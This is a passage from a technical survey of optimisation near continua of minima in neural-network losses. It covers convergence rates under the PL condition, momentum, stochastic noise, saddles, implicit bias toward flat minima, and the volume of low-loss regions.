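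The torus loss from the network with two squared hidden units has normal curvatures 2 and 8. With step 0.2, the error in the first radius is eventually multiplied by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 at each step, and the error in the second by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Both errors shrink at the same rate, though the second radius overshoots each time. A smaller step would slow the first radius and a larger one the second, so 0.2 is the best fixed step. In general the best step is 2/(L + μ), where L and μ are now the largest and smallest normal curvatures, and the factor is

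(L − μ)/(L + μ).

The convergence rate depends only on the ratio L/μ, called the condition number. Here μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian. Textbooks use the smallest eigenvalue, which is zero on a manifold of minima, so the formula would predict no progress.

Kassing and Kruse (2026), in *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition*, proved that this holds near any minimum where a loss with two continuous derivatives satisfies PL. For any step size γ below 2/L, gradient descent that comes close enough converges to a single minimum, and the distance to it eventually shrinks at each step by a factor of

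max(|1 − γμ|, |1 − γL|),

or one as close to it as desired. The proof straightens the manifold by a change of coordinates. In the normal directions the loss is then a quadratic to leading order. Movement along the manifold is negligible by comparison, because the gradient's tangential part is small compared with the distance to the manifold.

The simpler argument from PL gives a weaker guarantee because it combines the smallest and largest curvatures as if both occurred in the same direction. On the torus, it shows that each step multiplies the loss by at most 0.75, which guarantees a millionfold reduction in about 48 steps. With the best step size, the true factor is 0.6² = 0.36, and about 14 steps are enough.

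If we know part of the solution in advance, we can sometimes lower the condition number itself. Once we know that the second row of weights must have length 2, we can fix it at any vector of that length. This leaves only the circle loss, which has condition number 1 instead of 4. *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction Mappings* (Markou, Ajanthan and Gould, 2025) gives general conditions under which such a substitution helps. A badly chosen substitution can bend the remaining parameter space and add curvature.

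### Capture without compactness

*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) proves that gradient descent iterates that enter a small enough neighbourhood of an isolated minimum stay there and converge to it. Rebjock and Boumal extend this result to a compact set of minima with no other critical points nearby. They prove that the distance to the set goes to zero for any method that never increases the loss, takes steps that shrink to zero near the set, and accumulates only at critical points. Their theorem requires no curvature condition.

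The circle loss is at least 0.14 on the edges of the annulus between radius 0.5 and radius 1.5, and higher everywhere outside it. A method that never increases the loss therefore cannot leave the annulus once the loss is below 0.14. A general loss may have other low regions further away, and the condition on step lengths prevents the method from jumping into one of them.

For eˣy² there is no such barrier. On the edge of the strip |y| ≤ δ the loss is eˣδ², which comes arbitrarily close to zero as x goes to −∞. Rebjock and Boumal use the update

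(x, y) → (x − y², y),

which lowers the loss at every step and takes short steps near the axis. If y starts at 0.01, it stays at 0.01 forever while the loss goes to zero. The function is Morse-Bott at every minimum, so the curvature condition does not prevent this.

Gradient flow on eˣy² converges to the minimum (c, 0) along the parabola x = y²/4 + c. The bad update fails because its path is infinitely long. PL bounds the path length without requiring compactness, which matters for networks because the hyperbola xy = 1 and the rescaling orbits of larger networks are unbounded.

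### Newton's method and its safeguards

Newton's method takes the step −H⁻¹∇f, where H is the Hessian, so it divides the gradient by the curvature. Near a minimum with an invertible Hessian it converges quadratically, so the new error is at most a constant times the square of the old one. When the minima form a continuum, the Hessian has eigenvalues close to zero near every minimum, and a small gradient component along one of the corresponding eigenvectors can produce a very large step.

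Rebjock and Boumal give the example ½(x² + 1)y². Its minima form the x-axis, and it is Morse-Bott there. The determinant of the Hessian is y²(1 − 3x²), which vanishes at x = 1/√3 even off the axis. If one starts close to that line, at x = √((1 − t)/3) and y = √t, Newton's method moves to a point at distance

⅔(1 − t)/√t

from the axis. For t = 0.0001, the distance goes from 0.01 to about 67. The circle loss does not cause this trouble, because its gradient has no component along the flat direction.

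A trust-region method limits the effect of a poor quadratic model of the loss by minimising the model only within a radius Δ of the current point. It then compares the actual decrease with the predicted one, and rejects the step and shrinks Δ if the model was poor. Surprisingly, solving this subproblem exactly makes the method perform worse. Just inside the unit circle, the circle loss has slightly negative curvature in the tangent direction. The model therefore decreases without limit in that direction, and its exact minimiser within the trust region lies on the boundary. From (0, 0.99) with Δ = 0.5, the proposed step is about 0.01 outward and 0.5 sideways. The step length stays at Δ as the starting point approaches the circle.

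On the circle loss itself, the comparison would reject this step, since the loss would rise from about 0.0001 to 0.016. But changing the function far from the starting point can make the method accept the step, and Rebjock and Boumal conclude that even basic capture theorems fail. Any curved minimum manifold allows the same construction, because there are always points with negative curvature near a curved piece. If the loss were convex there, the minima would form a convex set and hence a flat piece of manifold.

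Cubic regularisation avoids the problem by adding a multiple of the cubed step length to the quadratic model. Near a minimum where PL holds, the resulting step is at most a constant times the distance to S, provided the Hessian changes at a bounded rate. Nesterov and Polyak showed in 2006 that the method converges faster than linearly under PL, with exponent 4/3. Later work proved quadratic convergence (exponent 2) when the subproblem is solved exactly, and Rebjock and Boumal proved it for approximate solutions too.

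Approximate solutions also fix the trust-region method. The crudest is a step along the negative gradient, with its length chosen to minimise the model within the trust region, and it gives linear convergence. Rebjock and Boumal proved in separate work that the usual solver, truncated conjugate gradients, gives faster than linear convergence. Zeng, Milzarek and colleagues (2026), in *A MINRES-based Linesearch Algorithm for Nonconvex Optimization with Non-positive Curvature Detection*, obtain rates arbitrarily close to quadratic with another iterative solver. Their guarantee that the method also avoids saddles holds only for exponents up to 4/3.

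### Can momentum help?

Momentum methods add to each step a fraction β of the previous one. Nesterov's version first moves ahead to

y_k = x_k + β(x_k − x_(k−1)),

and then takes the gradient step from y_k. For a quadratic with a large condition number, this reduces the number of steps from roughly L/μ to roughly its square root.

Feng and Yuan (2026), in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method*, proved that the same improvement holds near a continuum of minima, assuming only PL and two continuous derivatives. With step 4/(3L + μ) and the best β, the iterates converge to a single minimum, and the distance eventually shrinks by a factor arbitrarily close to

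1 − 2√μ/√(3L + μ).

| L/μ | Gradient descent, factor | Nesterov, factor | Steps for a thousandfold reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the torus) | 0.600 | 0.445 | 14 and 9 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.885 | 346 and 57 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | 0.9885 | about 34,500 and 595 |

Momentum does not carry the parameters far along the manifold, even though no slope slows them there, because to leading order the velocity in a tangent direction shrinks by the factor β at each step. The best β is smaller than the convergence factor (0.29 against 0.445 on the torus).

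In *Polyak's Heavy Ball Method Achieves Accelerated Local Rate of Convergence*, Kassing and Weissmann (2024) had already proved that this older momentum method accelerates local convergence, but their proof assumes that the objective has four continuous derivatives.

These theorems seem to contradict a result of Yue, Fang and Lin (2022). *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* proves that no method based on gradients alone can improve on gradient descent by more than a constant factor for all functions that satisfy PL everywhere. For any such method and any accuracy ε, some function requires at least a constant times (L/μ) log(1/ε) gradient evaluations.

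Their hard function resolves the conflict. It has T · t coordinates linked in a chain, where T is proportional to L/μ and t to log(1/ε). If only the first j coordinates have moved from their starting values, the gradient is zero in every coordinate after j + 1. Each evaluation therefore lets the method move at most one new coordinate, and reaching accuracy ε requires moving at least half of all the coordinates.

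The difficulty lies in reaching the region where the function is quadratic. A method must move every coordinate to enter that region, which takes at least T · t evaluations, twice the number in the lower bound. Once there, ordinary gradient descent would converge quickly. Before a final rescaling that leaves ratios unchanged, the Hessian at the minimum has eigenvalues between 1 and 5, however large L/μ is for the function as a whole. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from the curvature at the minimum, or from a continuum of minima, since the function has only one.

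The lower bound therefore concerns the path to the minimum, on a function chosen after fixing ε, while the local theorems keep the function fixed and describe the end of the path. Momentum provably helps once the parameters are close to the manifold, but PL alone does not guarantee that it helps before then.

Hermant (2026), in *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*, looks for an extra assumption that would guarantee acceleration. The condition is that the angle between the descent direction and the direction to a minimum stays well below 90 degrees. If the angle is small enough on average along the path, Nesterov's method has better bounds than gradient descent. Hermant also constructs a two-dimensional PL function that violates the condition, on which gradient descent is initially ahead of the momentum methods.

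Gradient descent converges more slowly to degenerate minima. When the Łojasiewicz exponent α is above ½, it needs on the order of ε^(−(2α − 1)) steps to reach accuracy ε, which is 1/√ε for a quartic valley. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2026) shows that no deterministic gradient method improves on this order for all such functions. (The α in the title is the reciprocal of the exponent used here.) Accelerated methods can improve on it when the function is also convex.

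### Stochastic gradient descent

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, which adds random noise to each step. Whether the parameters settle depends on what happens to this noise at the minima.

Under interpolation, the gradient noise vanishes at the minima, because every example is fitted exactly and contributes a zero gradient. On the torus, suppose that each step picks one of the two training examples at random and doubles its gradient, so that the average equals the full gradient. With step size 0.1, each step multiplies the error in the chosen radius by about 0.6 or −0.6, depending on the radius, and leaves the other radius unchanged. The expected squared error in each radius shrinks by a factor of (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68 per step. Full gradient descent at its best step size achieves 0.36 per step, but each step uses both examples. Two stochastic steps,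 which also use two example gradients, achieve 0.46.

Kassing and Kruse prove a general version. They assume that the mean squared noise is at most σ times the excess loss, and that the step size γ is below 2/(L + σ/2). The squared distance to the limit then eventually shrinks at a rate of

max((1 − γμ)² + γ²σμ/2, (1 − γL)² + γ²σL/2)

per step, the same as for a quadratic with a single minimum. In the torus example σ is about 16, so the limit on the step size is 0.125. That is exactly where the error in the second radius stops shrinking. The limit point is random, and there is a small probability that the noise throws the parameters out of the neighbourhood before they settle. One can make this probability as small as desired by starting closer.

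If the noise does not vanish, a constant step size leaves the parameters fluctuating around the manifold, so the step size has to decrease for them to converge. How fast it decreases affects the three kinds of convergence differently. An example is the trough-shaped loss ½y² in the plane, with independent noise of variance 1 added to each component of the gradient. With step sizes 1/k or 1/√k, the expected value of y² goes to zero, so the loss and the distance converge. But x follows a random walk whose variance is the sum of the squared step sizes. This sum is finite for 1/k, so x converges, but it grows like log k for 1/√k, so x keeps moving along the floor of the trough and never converges.

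Function-preserving symmetries do not directly contribute to this random walk. The loss on each example is constant along an orbit, so its gradient, and therefore the noise, is perpendicular to the orbit.

Rebjock and Boumal cite Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen (2020) as one of the few earlier analyses that assume the Morse-Bott property directly. That paper contains capture theorems and slower-than-linear rates for gradient descent, and probabilistic bounds for stochastic versions. Wojtowytsch (2023) analysed stochastic gradient descent near the minima under PL, then modelled in continuous time how the noise affects the path.

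### Saddles that are not isolated

All of this assumes that training gets close to a minimum, but it might instead converge to a saddle. A saddle is strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue −a. Near a strict saddle, each gradient descent step of size γ multiplies the component of the displacement from the saddle along the corresponding eigenvector by about 1 + γa. Only starting points for which this component is exactly zero can therefore converge to the saddle, and the set of such points has zero volume.

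This is enough when the saddles are isolated, because there are at most countably many of them, and a countable union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume. The argument fails for a continuum of saddles, because the starting points that lead to uncountably many saddles might together fill a region, just as uncountably many lines, each with zero area, fill a plane.

Panageas and Piliouras proved that gradient descent converges to a saddle only from a set of starting points with zero volume, even when the saddles are not isolated. Near a Morse-Bott manifold of saddles with index s in d-dimensional parameter space, the points whose paths stay nearby forever lie in a set of dimension d − s, which includes the directions along the manifold. This set has zero volume because s is at least 1. Countably many such neighbourhoods cover all the saddles. If the step size is below 1/L, where L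 is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, a gradient step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so the starting points that ever reach one of these sets also have zero volume.

On the torus loss, for example, the weight space is four-dimensional, and the starting points that converge to the circle of saddles with loss ¼ and index 2 lie in the plane where the first row of weights is zero.

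Every critical point of a Morse-Bott loss is either a local minimum or has a Hessian with a negative eigenvalue, so the theorem covers all its saddles and maxima. Other losses can have degenerate saddles with no negative eigenvalue. On x² + y³, for example, gradient descent with a small step converges to the origin from every nearby point with y > 0, even though the origin is not a minimum.

An optimiser that eventually escapes a saddle may still take many steps to do so. If the first row on the torus loss starts with length 0.001, a step size of 0.1 lengthens it by about 10 percent per step, so it takes nearly 70 steps to reach length 0.5. Noise can help because it adds a component in the escaping direction. Kassing and Kruse cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent avoids manifolds of strict saddles when its noise acts in every direction.

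Finding the saddles is sometimes useful, for example to map how the minima of a loss connect. High-index saddle dynamics finds them by reversing the gradient along the k eigenvectors with the lowest curvature, so it climbs in those directions and descends in the rest. On the torus loss near the circle of saddles, reversing the gradient in the two coordinates of the first row makes that row's length shrink by about 10 percent per step instead of growing.

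This method was derived for isolated saddles, but it also worked on continua of saddles. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain why for Morse-Bott functions in *Convergence of High-Index Saddle Dynamics for Degenerate Saddle Points on Critical Manifolds*. If the saddles have index s and form a manifold of dimension m, the method can reverse the gradient along any number of directions k from s to s + m and still converge linearly, provided that it starts nearby and computes the eigenvectors accurately. The extra directions are nearly tangent to the manifold, so there is almost no gradient along them to reverse. A user therefore doesn't need to know the index exactly. For the circle of saddles, both k = 2 and k = 3 work.

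Computing exact gradients and Hessians for a large network takes a lot of computation. Shi, Zhang and Du (2025), in *A Stochastic Algorithm for Searching Saddle Points with Convergence Guarantee*, replace both with random estimates and prove local convergence at a rate of 1/n in the number of steps n. In the simplest case they treat, where the climbing directions are known beforehand, they assume that the function curves strictly up or down in every direction, which excludes manifolds of saddles.

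## Which point on the manifold training selects

Near a minimum manifold, gradient descent converges to a single point, but the convergence theorems do not specify which one. Different points can compute different functions, and even points that compute the same function can differ in sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. On the hyperbola xy = 1, the sharpness is x² + y², which equals 2 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and is higher everywhere else. Where training ends depends on the starting point, the step size and the gradient noise.

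### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow on ½(xy − 1)² moves the two weights according to

dx/dt = −(xy − 1)y,
dy/dt = −(xy − 1)x.

Multiplying the first line by x and the second by y makes the right-hand sides equal, so x² − y² keeps its starting value c. The flow therefore follows the curve x² − y² = c until it meets xy = 1. From (2, 0.1), where c is 3.99, it ends near (2.06, 0.49). Since (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4(xy)², the sharpness there is √(c² + 4), or about 4.46. The flow reaches one of the flattest minima only if it starts with two equal nonzero weights.

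The conservation law comes from the rescaling symmetry. The loss is constant along the orbit, so its gradient is perpendicular to the orbit's direction (x, −y), which is also the direction in which x² − y² increases fastest. By the same argument, the squared length of each rectified linear unit's incoming weights and bias, minus the squared length of its outgoing weights, stays constant. For a product UVᵀ of two matrices, gradient flow conserves UᵀU − VᵀV, so layers that start balanced stay balanced.

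The starting point also determines the position along directions that don't come from a symmetry. In the network with two squared hidden units and perpendicular training inputs, whose minima form a torus, gradient flow changes the lengths of the two rows of weights but not their directions. The angle φ between the rows therefore keeps its initial value, which doesn't depend on the training data. The trained network's output on the new input (1, 1) is 5 + 4 cos φ, so it is 7 if the rows started 60 degrees apart and 3 if they started 120 degrees apart.

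### Steps too long for a steep minimum

Gradient descent with step size η multiplies a small error in the steepest direction by 1 − ηs at each step, where s is the sharpness. The error grows if s is above 2/η. At (2.06, 0.49), this happens for step sizes above about 0.45.

Finite steps also break the conservation law. If r = xy − 1 is the current error, one step changes x² − y² to

(x² − y²)(1 − η²r²).

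With small steps, r vanishes before this factor has much effect. If the step size is above the stability limit at the steep minimum, r cannot settle to zero there. Instead, the weights jump back and forth across the valley, and each jump reduces the imbalance between x and y, until the weights reach a part of the valley flat enough for the step size.

For example, if the weights start at (2.07, 0.53), close to the end point of the flow, and the step size is 0.5, the error grows from 0.1 to about 0.4 in nine steps and then decays. The weights settle where the sharpness is about 3.5, below the limit of 4 for this step size. With step size 0.6 and the original start (2, 0.1), the weights jump to (2.05, 1.06), (1.30, −0.38) and (0.96, 0.79) and then settle near (1.08, 0.93), where the sharpness is 2.02. For step sizes above 1, no minimum is stable.

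Something similar happens in real networks. Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin report in *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* that Cohen and colleagues (2021) often saw the sharpness hover just above 2/η during full-batch training while the loss oscillated, a regime called the "edge of stability". Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) explained it by a self-stabilising mechanism in which the oscillations oppose further growth in sharpness. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that in linear networks and matrix factorisation, long steps favour flat solutions, which amounts to favouring balanced layers, as it does for the two weights.

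### The slow drift that label noise causes

Noise from sampling the examples vanishes at a minimum that fits every example, so it cannot move the weights once they are there. Label noise does not vanish there, because each training step adds a fresh random error of variance σ² to each label before computing the gradient.

To see its effect, consider a straight valley with loss ½h(p)u², where p is the position along the floor, u the displacement across it and h the curvature. Label noise enters the gradient only through the derivatives of the network's outputs. At zero loss, its covariance is therefore proportional to the Hessian, so it acts only across the valley and has variance proportional to h. With batch size B, write τ = ησ²/B. Each step then multiplies u by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance ητh. The variance V of u settles where

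V = (1 − ηh)²V + ητh, so V = τ/(2 − ηh).

For short steps V is about τ/2, whatever the curvature, because steeper walls pull harder but also come with stronger noise. The loss has slope ½h′(p)u² along the floor, which averages to τh′(p)/4. The position p therefore drifts as if it were descending an extra loss τh(p)/4. With several normal directions the extra loss is

(τ/4) tr H,

a quarter of τ times the trace of the Hessian. The noise itself has no component along the manifold. The drift exists because the weights spend their time slightly off the floor, where the loss has a small slope towards the flatter part of the valley.

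A displacement across the valley decays in about 1/(ηh) steps, whereas noticeable movement along it takes on the order of 1/η² steps, because τ is proportional to η. So u runs through its whole distribution while p barely moves, which justifies averaging over u.

In the two-weight network, one can check the result without averaging over a valley. If the label is 1 + ε instead of 1, each step multiplies the imbalance x² − y² by 1 − η²(r − ε)², which for short steps is 1 − η²σ² on average. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, a displacement across the valley at (2.06, 0.49) decays by a factor of e in 22 steps, while the imbalance takes about 10,000. The sharpness falls from 4.46 to about 2.48 after 10,000 steps and to about 2.01 after 30,000.

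### What the noise theorems assume

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, found this effect for squared error and any architecture whose output has bounded derivatives up to third order. They proved that a zero-error point attracts training with label noise exactly when it locally minimizes the average squared gradient of the output among zero-error points. At zero error, this average equals the trace of the Hessian up to a constant factor. Their analysis is local, covering only about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4.

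The drift can change the function the network computes as well as its weights. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with one input and one output to fit a set of points. Without label noise, the fitted curve depended on the initial weights, and in one run its final length was about 5.2. With label noise, the network first fitted the points and then, much more slowly, straightened the curve between them, to a final length of about 4.3.

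Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis to movements of any size by chaining many local analyses together. They also kept the factor 2 − ηh, which gives the penalty

τ Σ (hᵢ/4 + ηhᵢ²/16 + η²hᵢ³/48 + …),

summed over the Hessian eigenvalues hᵢ. Longer steps thus penalise large eigenvalues disproportionately, and the penalty becomes infinite at the stability limit ηh = 2. The theorem assumes bounded derivatives, a step size safely below that limit and a start near a global minimum. It doesn't assume the Morse-Bott property. A weaker Łojasiewicz inequality is enough, which even quartic valleys satisfy. (Damian and colleagues call the PL inequality equivalent to local strong convexity, but that is true only at isolated minima.) The conclusion is correspondingly modest. At some step, the weights come close to a point where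 the penalised loss is nearly stationary, and this point need not be the flattest.

In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) explicitly assume the Morse-Bott property and a neighbourhood from which gradient flow converges to the manifold. They track the point that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. A gradient step hardly changes this point, so its motion comes from the noise. They derive the exact limiting motion over order η⁻² steps as the learning rate η goes to zero, for any noise covariance.

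The effect depends strongly on the covariance of the noise. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, V is inversely proportional to h, so the drift lowers only the logarithm of the curvature and is accompanied by a random walk along the floor. *Shape Matters* (2020) found that such noise gives too weak a preference for solutions of small norm, whereas label noise recovers the true solution even from a large starting point. Li and colleagues study a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights. To recover κ nonzero coefficients among d, label noise needs on the order of κ log d examples from any starting point, while gradient descent from a large one needs on the order of d. According to *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021), too much noise slows or prevents convergence, and in that paper's experiments the noise stops after 1,000 steps.

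More recent work gives stronger conclusions and covers other optimisers. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, for the networks it studies, label noise brings the weights close to a global minimum of the trace on the manifold, in about log(1/ε)/η² steps for accuracy ε. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) studies Adam, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by its typical size. With label noise, the typical size of the i-th coordinate is proportional to √Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. The variance of the i-th weight is then proportional to 1/√Hᵢᵢ, and the averaging argument gives a penalty proportional to Σ √Hᵢᵢ instead of Σ Hᵢᵢ.

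### When no point is flatter than another

The normal curvatures are constant along the sphere of minima of ¼(|x|² − y)² and along the torus, where they are 2 and 8. The trace and the sharpness are therefore also constant, so a drift that lowers either one has no preferred direction. Label noise changes the lengths of the two rows in the torus network but not their directions, and φ keeps its initial value however long training lasts.

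When the training inputs are correlated, with dot product c, the curvatures 5 ± √(9 + 16c² cos² φ) vary along the torus. Their sum is still 10, so to leading order label noise still causes no drift along the torus. But the sharpness, which is the larger curvature, now varies and is lowest at φ = 90 degrees. A method that lowers the largest eigenvalue therefore moves towards that angle. Label noise with larger steps does too, because of the term in hᵢ².

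Adam behaves differently even for perpendicular inputs, so which point counts as flat depends on the optimiser as well as the loss. The diagonal of the Hessian contains twice the squares of the weights, so Σ √Hᵢᵢ is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. On the torus, this sum is lowest where each row has a single nonzero entry.

### Critically damped Polyak steps

Caporali and colleagues proposed a method that seeks flat minima without noise and without changing the loss. It is gradient descent with the step size

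η = 4 exp(−κL) L/|∇L|²,

where κ ≥ 0 is a damping parameter and the lowest possible loss is zero. The fraction L/|∇L|² is Polyak's classical step size. In a valley ½su² it equals 1/(2s), so multiplying it by 4 gives 2/s, exactly the stability limit. Without damping, each step reflects u to −u. The damping makes the reflection slightly shorter, so that

u becomes (1 − 2 exp(−κL)) u.

The method doesn't need to compute the sharpness, because the step size adapts to it.

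Their basic model is a loss ½n·H(p)n, with p on the manifold and n normal to it. If H is constant, p never moves and n keeps its length, but n turns towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue s. If H varies with p, the loss also has a slope ½|n|²∇s along the manifold once n has turned. Multiplied by the step size 2/s, this gives

p_(k+1) = p_k − |n_k|² ∇log s(p_k) + smaller terms.

So p follows gradient descent on the logarithm of the sharpness, with step size |n|². If |n| shrank too fast, the drift would end early. With the damping, |n| shrinks only like 1/√k, so the steps along the manifold shrink like 1/k. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite, so p can still travel any distance, though very slowly.

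The theorem holds for Morse-Bott losses with five continuous derivatives whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is strictly greater than the second largest at every point of the manifold. The damping must be strong enough, the iterates must stay in a bounded region, and the starting point must be close to the manifold with some component along the top eigenvector. To prove convergence to one point, Caporali and colleagues also assume that the region contains only one critical point of the sharpness and that this point is a strict local minimum. They give an example where the sharpness has a global minimum of 2 and a local minimum of 6, and the method can end at either.

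They tested it well beyond these conditions. A rectified network with 512 hidden units learned from a teacher with 8. During 2,000 steps of ordinary stochastic training the sharpness stayed roughly constant, and it fell only after the switch to the new step sizes. Fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 for 400 steps gave these averages over three runs:

| Optimiser | Sharpness | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
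| Before fine-tuning | 1,475 | 3.73 |
| AdamW | 486 | 3.18 |
| Normalised gradient descent | 1,977 | 3.46 |
| Critically damped Polyak, movement per step at most 0.1 | 27 | 3.28 |

Normalised gradient descent, which takes steps of fixed length, also lowers the sharpness in theory but never gets closer to the manifold than about one step length. It did better on other models than on GPT-2. In one of three GPT-2 runs with a looser cap on movement, the new method left the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights and the sharpness rose. The new method also consistently raised the sharpness under the mean-field parametrisation, a different way of scaling a network's weights. Caporali and colleagues suspect this happens because the largest eigenvalues are too close together under that parametrisation.

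### Small initial weights and the nuclear norm

Small initialisation also affects which solution training reaches. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient flow on matrix factorisation, started near zero, ends close to the solution X = UUᵀ with the smallest nuclear norm. For such a matrix the nuclear norm is the trace, which equals |U|², and minimising it tends to give a matrix of low rank. They proved the conjecture for a single measurement, and for commuting measurement matrices Aᵢ when the flow starts at a multiple of the identity.

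Belabbas began with the first stretch of the flow. While U is tiny, the predicted measurements are negligible beside the targets yᵢ, and the flow is nearly linear:

dU/dt = AU, with A = Σ yᵢAᵢ.

The component of U along each eigenvector of A grows exponentially at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component along the top eigenvector soon dominates. If the two largest eigenvalues are 2 and 1 and U starts at size 10⁻⁶, the second component is about a thousandth of the first by the time U reaches size 1 (ignoring the slowdown near the end). With a small enough start, U therefore comes arbitrarily close to a rank-one matrix, relative to its size.

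Training can pass near a rank-one matrix and still end at a matrix of rank two. On the torus with perpendicular inputs, the second row first grows four times as fast as the first, which makes U nearly rank one. The first row catches up later in its own direction, so the final matrix has rank two unless the rows started parallel or opposite.

Belabbas found a condition, called a tame spectrum, that keeps the flow heading toward a minimum with the lowest nuclear norm. The measurement matrices have a tame spectrum if their sum has one large eigenvalue and its other nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. The rank spread condition must also hold, and the leading eigenvector v must have a nonzero part vᵢ in each measurement's block. When the flow starts from a rank-one matrix, each block Xᵢ is a vector, and if every Xᵢ starts as a multiple of vᵢ, it remains one. These multiples form a q-dimensional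 subspace, where q is the number of measurements. The loss has 2^q minima in this subspace, one for each choice of signs for the coefficients. The nuclear norm is lowest at the two minima whose coefficients all have the same sign. The top eigenvector of A also has coefficients of one sign, so the flow enters the subspace on the same side as one of these two minima.

It remains to show that the flow stays on that side. For two measurements, Belabbas constructs a region that the flow cannot leave, but only sketches the construction for more. There is also no proof that U stays near rank one until the end if it starts at full rank, only an argument that it should when the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the others is wide.

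The simulations are consistent with this. In 10,000 random problems with three measurements, the average error fell quickly as the gap widened, and making the smaller eigenvalues unequal raised it only slightly. In four dimensions, the error seemed to vanish as the initialization shrank to zero when the eigenvalues were 1, 1, 1 and 2, but not when they were 1, 1, 2 and 2. Belabbas concludes that the conjecture is "mostly true" but false in its strictest form, which seems fair.

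Label noise can lead to the same solution without a small initialization. For random Gaussian measurements of a d × d matrix, Blanc and colleagues calculated that the expected penalty is 2(d + 1)|U|², a multiple of the nuclear norm. They then tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements, starting from the identity matrix. Training error soon reached zero with or without label noise, but test error stayed high unless label noise was added, in which case it also went to zero. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports the same for products of several matrices, where the trace of the Hessian and the nuclear norm fell together during training with label noise.

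### Does flatness explain generalisation?

People have long suspected that flat minima generalise better. Caporali and colleagues cite experiments by Keskar and colleagues (2017) in which training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse results on new data. They also cite Dziugaite and Roy (2017), who derived generalisation bounds using the fact that small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly at a flat minimum.

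The standard objection is that sharpness depends on how the function is parametrised. On the hyperbola, the minimum (10, 0.1) is about fifty times as sharp as (1, 1), but the network computes the same function at both, so it generalises equally well. Dinh and colleagues proved in 2017 that rescaling the weights of a rectified network can make any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. High sharpness alone is therefore not evidence of poor generalisation.

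Caporali and colleagues reply that their statements concern the parametrisation in which training takes place. This is a good answer as far as selection goes, because the curvature in the coordinates the optimiser uses determines where it moves. But the answer doesn't establish whether the chosen function is a good one.

Another reply is to compare functions only at their flattest representatives. Among all pairs with xy = m, the lowest sharpness is 2|m|, which depends only on the function. Label noise moves the weights towards such representatives, so after a long drift any remaining differences in flatness come from differences between functions. This removes the ambiguity caused by rescaling, but it doesn't show that flatness is related to generalisation.

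The torus with correlated inputs shows that the connection can fail. Let the dot product of the inputs be c = 0.8. The nuclear norm of a solution is then

(5 − 3.2 cos φ)/0.36,

which is 5 at φ = 0 and about 13.9 at φ = 90 degrees. The solution of rank one and smallest nuclear norm, which a tiny start selects, lies at φ = 0, and that is one of the sharpest places on the torus, with sharpness 9.4. The flattest solutions, with sharpness 8, have rank two. If the truth has low rank, the sharp solution generalises better. Gaussian measurements favour flat solutions of low rank because their randomness makes the trace track the nuclear norm.

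The language-model experiments suggest that flatness has more to do with tolerance to changes in the weights than with performance on held-out data. The flattest GPT-2 in the table above did not have the lowest validation loss. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a phase of critically damped Polyak steps followed by Adam reduced the sharpness about sevenfold compared with Adam alone, but test perplexity was almost identical, at 12.17 and 12.16. After simple rounding of the weights to four bits in groups of 64, the flatter model had the lower perplexity, 15.2 against 16.2. Even this relation was loose, since another curvature-aware method reached an even lower sharpness but had a perplexity of 16.3 after the same rounding. Rounding disturbs the weights in every direction, so the damage does not depend on the largest eigenvalue alone.

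## Volume near the minima and the learning coefficient

The damage from rounding trained weights depends on how much of the space around them still has low loss. The volume of this low-loss region reflects all directions at once, and one can calculate it for a Morse-Bott loss.

### The volume of a thin tube

Let S be a compact minimum manifold of codimension k, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near S whose excess loss is at most ε. If the normal curvatures at a point p of S are h₁, …, h_k, the small normal displacements that keep the excess below ε fill an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/hᵢ). The low-loss region is a thin tube around S with this ellipsoid as its cross-section. Adding up the cross-sections gives

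V(ε) ≈ ω_k (2ε)^(k/2) ∫_S det(H_N)^(−1/2),

where ω_k is the volume of the unit ball in k dimensions and det(H_N) is the product of the normal curvatures.

For the torus loss, k = 2, the normal curvatures are 2 and 8, and the torus has area 8π². The formula gives V(ε) = π · 2ε · 8π²/4 = 4π³ε, which is exact for ε up to ¼.

The curvatures affect only the constant in front of ε^(k/2). For a general analytic loss the volume behaves like

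V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is a positive rational number, the learning coefficient, and m is a positive whole number, the multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define both at a single minimum by measuring the volume in a small ball around it. At a Morse-Bott minimum λ = k/2 and m = 1.

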